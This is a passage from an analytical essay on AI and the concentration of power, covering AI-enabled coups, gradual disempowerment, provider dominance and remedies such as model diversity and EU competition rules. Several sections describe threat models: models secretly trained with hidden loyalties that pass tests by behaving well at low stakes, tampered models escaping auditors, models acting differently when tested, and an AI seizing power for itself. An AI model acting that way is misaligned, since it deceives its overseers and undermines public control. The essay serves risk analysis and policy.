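History supports the first premise fairly well. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. A government also needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the historian Charles Tilly's view that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. It contrasts these with *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income and can more easily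 ignore their citizens. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes won't necessarily stop listening to them.

The second premise is mostly a forecast. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but their forecast for all human occupations did not reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought and a prominent proponent of the argument, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI never improved beyond its level then.

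However, a ruler only has to replace the workers who could stop him. There is already some evidence that AI can help with this. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research by Beraja and colleagues which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress it.

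The third premise depends on AI being easy to copy. A billionaire who wants a thousand more engineers has to find, persuade and organize them. With capable enough AI, he could instead run a thousand more copies of it, provided he could get the chips. It is an open question whether those copies would reliably do what he wanted.

### Seizing power deliberately

The most direct danger is an AI-enabled coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in their report *AI-Enabled Coups* that one person could, in the extreme, have millions of superintelligent systems helping him seize power (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Exclusive access to advanced AI could also help with older methods, such as propaganda or finding loopholes in a constitution.

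A military coup normally needs officers who will give illegal orders and soldiers who will follow them. If autonomous weapons replaced the soldiers, the plotters would need control of the weapons instead. 80,000 Hours suggests they could get it by building the systems to obey a head of state rather than the law, by hacking them, or by making them secretly loyal to the plotters. They might need only part of the army, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power while the rest stood aside.

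A *hidden loyalty* is a tendency, deliberately trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work normally for everyone else. Ordinary tests could miss it if the model behaved well whenever the stakes were low. If developers used that model to help build later models, the loyalty could carry over to them. The favouritism that Finke and Casper measured in four companies' models is far milder and may be accidental, so it is poor evidence that anyone has built such a loyalty.

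Concentrated AI provision makes some plots to seize power much easier. Suppose a plotter needs to corrupt the AI systems of five institutions, including the army, the police and the courts, and each tampered model has a 20% chance of escaping detection. If five unrelated providers supply the institutions, the chance that all five models go undetected is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five institutions use the same model, the chance is 20%. Auditors may also be using that model to look for tampering, which could make detection even less likely.

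Using different models doesn't protect against a plot that needs control of only one of the five institutions. A plotter who tampered with five separate models would have a 67% chance that at least one escaped detection. An army that buys from several suppliers therefore also needs to prevent any one supplier's systems from acting alone.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone plotting a coup with AI would have to trust the AI, since they couldn't easily use other people to control it. If the AI had aims its makers never intended, it could take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes a reckless plotter's attempt more dangerous for everyone.

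Even a successful coup would not by itself concentrate power to an extreme degree, because no single government makes all the world's important decisions. The plotters would still have to deal with other countries.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require a conspiracy. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors are doing so, and a government automates its offices to save money or keep up with other states. Each decision may be sensible, but over time people lose the influence they had as workers who could strike, customers with wages to spend and taxpayers the state relied on.

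People would still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues think votes work partly because governments also need the voters. Hadshar imagines a future American election in which parties use big technology companies' biased systems to choose candidates, and the candidates compete to offer jobless voters the most generous payments. Voters get richer and mostly don't object, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

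Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money could make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would leave citizens dependent on the state, when previously the state had depended on them. A government that paid most people's incomes could threaten to cut them off. Redistribution would still be better than poverty, but people would need protection for their payments that didn't rely on the goodwill of whoever was in office.

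This version could happen without market concentration. A thousand small providers could bring it about, perhaps faster than three large ones, because competition would lower prices and encourage everyone to automate. The influence that the public loses might also pass to AI systems that no one effectively controls, rather than to a few people. But if a few companies supply those systems and pay most of the taxes, governments have a strong reason to keep those companies happy, and the companies are more likely to gain that influence.

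People can hand work to AI without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Voters can also act while governments still need them, as they did in 2026 when they rejected data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that hold back to lose out to those that don't. This competition is a serious problem between countries, but within one country a law can restrain all the companies at once.

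### Economic dominance

Carvalho's scenario combines commercial power with the loss of mutual dependence. He presents it as a *tail risk*, an unlikely but very bad outcome. In it, governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules and give them money and security. The companies use these advantages to buy energy suppliers, chip makers and businesses that use AI, until they own much of the economy.

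AI providers can also take a large part of other companies' profits, through what economists call the *hold-up problem*. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI agents that cost $4 million. Once the staff have gone, the provider could raise its price to nearly $10 million before the firm would save money by hiring people again. If a competitor offers equally good agents for $5 million, the provider can't charge much more than that, unless switching is expensive.

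The same dependence gives the provider political power. The provider could cut off a critic or give him an agent that works slightly less well. Carvalho notes that the critic might struggle even to prove that his agent had been made worse. A provider could also withdraw its AI from a whole country, much as a union calls a general strike.

These threats work only if customers can't switch to another provider. Carvalho thought the cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 had made a more open market much more likely, and the OECD's evidence of growing competition among developers supports this view. But Carvalho adds that power could shift to companies that build products, such as personal agents, on top of the models.

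Carvalho's deeper worry, which doesn't depend on market concentration, is that a rich family with robots might need neither workers nor customers. He argues that European elites accepted democracy and the welfare state in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. He imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and run its household, leaving no sales or wages to tax. A government could still tax the land and the robots, but only if it remained strong enough to collect.

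### Asking the interested party

80,000 Hours illustrates a further danger with a hypothetical company, Apex, that wants to merge with its rival Paradox. The merged company would control 60% of the computing power used for American AI. When the president proposes blocking the merger, economic models produced with Apex's technology predict that this would be disastrous. Citizens ask their AI assistants about the merger, but most of the assistants run on Apex or Paradox models and give persuasive arguments that it is good for the country.

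In this story, having two providers doesn't help, because both want the merger. An assistant from a third company that stood to lose from the deal would be more useful, even if it were biased too. Differences in the providers' interests matter more here than differences in how their models are built.

Hadshar is especially concerned about journalists and judges, whose work helps to keep powerful people in check. She expects events to move so fast that people in these jobs will have to use AI to keep up. She also thinks the danger has a limit, since people might stop using obviously untrustworthy assistants. A mild bias could do more damage because it would give them less reason to stop.

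Current evidence doesn't suggest that providers have captured public opinion. In experiments, most of the effect that assistants have on people's views fades, and American voters remain wary of AI even though many people use it.

### Whether rivals and governments could stop it

The premise that nobody could stop the leaders is the most speculative. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Leading AI models also tend to be overtaken within months. A provider that tried to take over would face competitors with similar technology and governments with armies.

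*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could nevertheless grow. If two economies grow at a steady 11% a year and one is a year ahead, it is always 11% larger. But suppose AI makes growth keep speeding up, so that an economy's output after *t* years is 100/(10 − *t*). The leader follows the same curve one year ahead.

| Year | Follower's output | Leader's output | Lead |
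|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| 8 | 50 | 100 | 100% |

No real economy could follow this curve for long, because output would become infinite. The example also assumes that the follower can't copy the leader, but AI companies now learn from one another's models quickly. A leader could try to prevent this copying. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the view that a country with superintelligent AI could forcibly stop everyone else's AI programmes. Rivals who expected that would have a reason to attack first, so rivalry might prevent one country from dominating the others, but only at the risk of war.

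Rivals also help explain why past tyrannies ended. Hadshar points out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries with different systems. A single world power would face neither threat. She also suggests that several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves, though she doesn't know whether that will be technically possible.

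Governments can tax companies, break them up or arrest their executives, and the Pentagon dispute showed that they can also threaten a provider's business with other customers. This power makes a takeover by a company less plausible than one by a government, or by officials and executives working together. Measures against one of these dangers can increase another. Hadshar's example is checking AI systems for hidden loyalties. This would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but it would also prevent a well-meaning company from building in a way to disable its systems if a government abused them.

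The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that change will come quickly enough to overwhelm these checks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform society over decades, because organizations are slow to change how they work. Legislatures and courts could then have time to respond to problems as they appeared. They describe this as the median outcome and don't claim to be certain. Slow adoption would protect well against a sudden seizure of power, but much less against the gradual loss of influence, which could take decades anyway.

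### Wide access as a protection and a danger

Narayanan and Kapoor think that attempts to prevent an AI catastrophe could themselves concentrate power. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence would require giving companies and governments more power. He and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They would protect institutions such as a free press and often make powerful AI more widely available, so that no small group has it to itself.

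The opposing worry is that wide access would give terrorists and criminals the technology too. Carvalho expects advanced AI to help discover new weapons of mass destruction, and thinks governments may restrict it for that reason. Restricting it could protect the public but also give the few approved companies a legal monopoly.

A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, objects that keeping AI out of dangerous hands relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Narayanan adds that restrictions make shocks more sudden when they come. This is a good argument about fraud and many cyberattacks, which people can learn to resist through experience, but it is much less reassuring about an engineered disease, because the first failure could kill millions. A government could reasonably restrict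 the few capabilities that might cause such a disaster and leave the rest widely available.

Even completely open models would not make everyone equally powerful. A citizen with a laptop can run one copy of a small model, while a company with large data centres can run millions of copies of a better one. If AI replaces most labour, control of computing power could matter more than access to the models. Widespread use of one open-weight model could also spread a hidden loyalty that its developer trained into it before release. Outsiders could at least examine the weights, although nobody can yet be sure of finding such a loyalty that way.

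## What could reduce dependence on a few models

Most remedies address either correlated errors or the influence of AI providers, but not both. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders search for a hidden loyalty, but every copy of the model still makes the same mistakes. Opening phones to rival assistants weakens Google's hold on its users but doesn't change the errors those assistants make. A hospital that runs three very different models may still depend on the companies that supply them.

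### Combining models or choosing between them at random

An institution can reduce correlated errors using models that already exist. It can ask several models and take the majority answer, which improves accuracy. Or it can send each case to one model chosen at random, which doesn't improve accuracy but makes it less likely that everyone gets the same wrong answer.

Suppose everyone in a town asks the same yes/no question and three models are available, each right 90% of the time. The models' errors may be independent, or all three may be wrong on the same 5% of questions and err independently on the rest.

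| Arrangement | One person is wrong (independent errors) | Everyone is wrong (independent errors) | One person is wrong (blind spot) | Everyone is wrong (blind spot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each person gets a random model | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Everyone gets the majority answer | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

For most questions, it is best to take the majority answer from several models, because this misleads fewer people. Choosing a model at random is better when the main danger is that everyone makes the same error, as when a false rumour about a bank could start a run on it. Both methods lose much of their benefit when the models share errors, as models from different companies often do.

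Both methods have drawbacks. Three models use about three times as much computing power as one, and a majority vote doesn't work for an essay or a travel plan. Randomising can give two identical loan applicants different decisions, which neither is likely to consider fair.

Adding providers helps little if their models make similar errors. Averaging two models whose errors correlate at 0.3 reduces the variance of the error to 65% of a single model's. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the same reduction takes eight models.

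### Training models to fail on different cases

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold ask whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Their answer depends on why a model fails that person.

Some failures come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers it starts from. Training again on the same data with new random numbers may produce a model that correctly judges an applicant the first model got wrong. Other failures come from the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual but creditworthy group, and a lender has 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that none of the records comes from this group, in which case fifty models trained on them could all reject its members. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper proves that extra models can't, in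 general, make up for missing data of this kind.

Its main positive result concerns *replicable* training. If a developer trains on two datasets from the same source with the same random numbers, the two resulting models must give the same verdict on any particular person, except with a small probability *ρ*. Suppose a single training run misjudges someone with probability *q*, where *q* is below one half. Then for at least a fraction 1 − √*ρ* of possible datasets,

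probability that all *k* models misjudge her ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*

Replicability means that the verdict depends mostly on the random numbers, so each set of random numbers has a usual verdict. If 10% of training runs misjudge her, at most 20% of the sets can have a wrong usual verdict, because each of those sets is wrong more than half the time. This is where 2*q* comes from. The √*ρ* allows for a dataset on which some sets don't give their usual verdict. Each of the *k* models uses new random numbers, so each added model reduces the chance that they all fail.

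If *q* is 10% and *ρ* is 0.0001, three models would all fail her at most 0.9% of the time, for at least 99% of datasets. But the data needed for replicable training grows roughly with 1/*ρ*², which is 100 million here. Training each model on a separate dataset needs only three times as much data and lowers the 0.9% figure to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues accept that separate datasets are usually the better choice.

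A developer that can't get more data can train two models on separate halves of the data it has. Each may be less accurate than a single model trained on everything, but the guaranteed upper limit on how often both fail together is lower than the limit on how often the single model fails. This assumes that the data contain no errors and that the type of model can fit them perfectly. Otherwise, the two models could fail together almost as often as one fails alone.

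The paper is theoretical, covers only yes/no decisions and tests no language models. It also explains why a shared base model can undo the benefit of separate data. Suppose one base model in ten always misjudges a certain applicant and the other nine never do. If three lenders each pick a base model at random, all three will misjudge her one time in 1,000. If they share one randomly chosen model, all three will misjudge her one time in ten. For general assistants, separate data would also be hard to find. A popular falsehood appears on thousands of web pages, so if a developer divides the web into three parts, each part will probably contain it.

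### Keeping some decisions human

People can catch a model's mistakes only if they still form their own judgements. A bank could let staff decide a random 2% of loan applications without seeing the model's recommendation. If staff lend to people the model would have rejected, the bank learns whether those people repay, which it wouldn't find out by following the model. These decisions would be slower, and worse if the model is more accurate than the staff.

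This practice would also keep staff used to making decisions themselves. Ghosh and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots can make people's work look better while hindering their critical thinking, and can raise their confidence without raising their skill. People may also spot a model's errors in their own field but trust it in fields where they can't check its answers. A manager who has approved a model's recommendations for years may therefore be a weak safeguard, even if the law requires a human signature.

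### Assistants that show several views

To counter slant, Ghosh and colleagues propose that assistants show several personas side by side, each with a different perspective, instead of a single answer. Someone who asks about school vouchers might see how a teacher, an economist and a parent would each argue. The user then has to compare the arguments, and no one view looks like the neutral answer.

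One model can play every persona, which keeps the cost low but doesn't reduce shared errors. All three personas would give an Arizona voter the same wrong ballot deadline. An assistant that showed answers from several companies' models would be more likely to reveal a mistake, though most of the models also got the Arizona deadline wrong. The provider also chooses which personas appear, and could leave out a view it dislikes or give a fringe view equal space.

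Researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated scores or expert ratings, so there is little evidence yet on how users would respond. Personas can also fade within about eight exchanges as the model drifts from its instructions. Weak demand could be a bigger problem. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted overly agreeable chatbots more and rated them higher, so a provider that shows its users disagreement might lose them to one that doesn't.

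### Published rules and outside tests

Some providers publish a *constitution* or *model spec* describing the values and behaviour they train a model to have. This lets outsiders check the model against the company's promises. Grok's failures after xAI published its instructions show that publication doesn't ensure the model behaves as promised.

Outside testers can check models for both political lean and loyalty to their maker. For loyalty, Finke and Casper's method of presenting the same scandals to every company's models is a good starting point, because no one has to decide what the perfect answer would be. Tests of political lean should use several question formats, since the format can change the result. Both kinds of test need to be repeated after every update, preferably through ordinary user accounts, because a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Testing is therefore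 a permanent expense, and testers have a reason to be lenient if the providers pay them directly.

Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that the law should either make personal agents act for their users or make sure users know when an agent is acting for a company. Disclosure is easier to enforce but probably less effective. In the experiment where people read a warning that ChatGPT was biased, ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect.

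### Opening phones to rival assistants

The European Union has gone furthest in limiting how companies bundle assistants with other products. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for *gatekeepers*, large platforms that other businesses need to reach users. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the DMA gives regulators the tools to stop a single company from coming to dominate the market for AI services.

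Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, distinguish the danger that a phone's operating system will shut out rival agents from the danger that a powerful agent will itself become a gatekeeper. The DMA already has rules against shutting out rivals. A gatekeeper must let users uninstall a pre-installed agent unless it is essential, and must give rival agents the same access to the phone's features as its own agent gets. It may also have to show users a screen where they choose an agent. Bostoen and Krämer note that the DMA covers the cloud services AI models run on, but not the models themselves.

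In July 2026 the European Commission told Google how to apply the access rule to Android, the system on 60% of EU users' phones. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), people will be able to wake a rival assistant with a voice command and have it book a taxi through another app. The decision covers 11 features (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*), and Google has until August 2027 to open most of them.

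Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the final version for giving Google too much control. Google, or a body it approves, will decide which assistants qualify for five of the most valuable features, including the ability to read other apps' data and operate the screen. Google may also suspend an assistant if it has evidence that the assistant is causing serious harm. In an earlier case about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from the access rule.

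There is good reason to vet assistants, since an agent that can operate the screen could empty a bank account. But Google shouldn't judge its own competitors. An independent certifier would remove that conflict of interest, though it would need funding and enough expertise.

Europeans may also have to wait longer for new products. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple planned to release its iOS 27 phone software in the EU without its new Siri AI. Apple said the DMA would force it to give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device. The Commission replied that Apple had failed to develop a secure way to comply and had asked for a blanket exemption.

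### The WhatsApp order

Regulators can act quickly, as a dispute over WhatsApp shows. In October 2025, its owner, Meta, changed its business terms to exclude rival assistants. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity lost access in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Meta let rivals back in March for a fee, but the European Commission considered the fee more than they could afford. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access during its investigation, until June 2029 at the latest (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

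The Commission used ordinary competition law, which lets it issue temporary orders to prevent serious and irreparable harm. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that Meta's position was weaker because it had withdrawn access it once gave. If a company has never offered access, regulators generally have to show that competitors can't do without it. A platform that expects to launch its own agent might therefore decide never to give rivals access.

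Meta said it would appeal and objected that the order lets OpenAI use a service for free that other businesses pay for. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that rivals didn't need WhatsApp. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July, but only in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The order restored access but may not make the market for assistants less concentrated, because it also helps ChatGPT, the assistant with the most users.

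### Taking an agent's memory elsewhere

Someone who leaves a personal agent may want to take what it has learned about them. Von Thun's proposed remedies include limits on bundling, a ban on invasive surveillance, and rules for easy switching. EU data protection law already gives people the right to move data they have supplied to a company, but regulators' guidance excludes what the company has inferred from that data. A user might therefore be unable to transfer an agent's inference that they hate early flights. Agents would also need a common format for such records, and every transfer would create another opportunity for theft.

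Easy switching would also help with Bostoen and Krämer's second danger, a powerful agent that becomes a gatekeeper. Colville warns that such an agent could charge shops high commissions or favour companies that pay. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, France's competition authority has described a similar shift in an advisory opinion, without accusing any company of breaking the law. When the Commission first reviewed the DMA, the Open Markets Institute complained that it was not adapting the law to new technology.

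### Mergers and the law in Britain and the United States

Merger control works best against deals between companies that are already large. Under the 2023 US guidelines, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. By Sensor Tower's figures, a merger of Google's and Anthropic's assistants would raise the index by about 570 points. If Google bought a start-up with 0.5% of the market, the index would rise by only 28 points, even if the start-up might have become a serious rival. Investments are even harder to stop. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic didn't qualify for a merger investigation.

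Since 2025 the UK authority has been able to set special rules for companies it gives *strategic market status*. It gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. The decision covered Google's AI search summaries but not its Gemini assistant.

The United States has no equivalent of the DMA and relies mainly on court cases. In September 2025 a federal judge, having found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for several products, including Gemini. He also ordered it to share some search data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The case began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so court cases may be too slow for a market that changes within months.

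### Suppliers that banks cannot easily replace

Financial regulators have separate rules for technology companies that many banks depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors inspect suppliers they consider critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. The UK Treasury has been able to designate critical suppliers under a similar scheme since January 2025. US banking regulators can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, but have no comparable system for designating critical ones.

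These rules are mainly about outages and cyberattacks. A bank could satisfy them by keeping a backup copy of its credit model in a second data centre, but both copies would make the same errors about borrowers. To find that kind of dependence, supervisors would need to know which model each bank uses for which decisions.

The EU may also regulate the largest cloud companies under the Digital Markets Act. Amazon and Microsoft have about 30% and 25% of the European market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. If the Commission brings their cloud services under the Act, the companies will have six months to comply with rules against locking in customers and favouring their own products. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reports that the decision was due in November 2026 but could be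 delayed.

### Public models, open weights and bargaining over data

A government could pay for a model and offer it to everyone. Switzerland's public universities released one, Apertus, in 2025, with its weights and details of its training data. The developers of a public model don't need to sell advertising or please investors, and schools and agencies can switch to it if a private provider raises its prices. But keeping it nearly as capable as the best private models would be expensive, and if it were trained on the same web text, it would probably repeat many of their errors.

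Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that open models are enough to spread power, partly because people may need a lot of capital to profit from them. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information form groups to negotiate with AI companies. One newspaper has little leverage, because a developer can train on others that report the same facts. If a thousand newspapers negotiate together, the developer has much more to lose by refusing their terms. The newspapers could ask for payment, reports on how the company uses their work, or limits on that use.

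Competition law is an obstacle because a thousand newspapers that agree on a price may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or expand the exemptions for such groups. The newspapers would also have to stop developers from getting their articles without permission. Even if the plan worked, it could help the largest providers, which can afford licences that start-ups can't.

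### When remedies conflict

Requiring organizations to use different models can make individual decisions less accurate. Suppose three banks all use a model that wrongly rejects 8% of good applicants, and a regulator makes two of them switch to models that wrongly reject 12%. The average bank now rejects 10.7% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the share of good applicants rejected by all three banks falls from 8% to 0.1%. That may be worthwhile for loans, because an applicant needs only one acceptance, but a similar change would be harmful in diagnosing a rash, since most patients see one doctor and want the most accurate answer.

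A remedy for market power can also make AI systems' errors more similar. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with rivals in the EU, including providers of chatbots that search the web. This should help smaller companies compete, but if their products all use Google's data to choose which pages to read, more of them may repeat outdated information from the same page.

Open weights make the dangers of wide access harder to reverse. If a company discovers that its model can help someone design a pathogen, it can withdraw the model from its own service, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing models before releasing their weights would reduce this risk, but it would also delay open competitors and give whoever approves the release some power over the market.

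State oversight of what assistants say could create the influence it is meant to prevent, because officials would decide what counts as neutral, as they can under the US purchasing order. It would be safer to require providers to publish their rules and let several independent groups test their assistants, without the state approving any answers. Those groups may disagree, but users could see why.

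Competition rules leave less room for political control of content, but officials could still threaten to fine a company because they dislike what its assistant says. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google for breaking the DMA, in part for favouring its own services in search (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The case did not concern political answers. Still, outsiders can judge whether regulators treat companies alike only if they can see how each one complies. According to Wolters Kluwer's article, the Commission's draft rules for Android would have made Google prepare public versions of all its progress reports, but the final rules automatically require one only for the last report on each feature.
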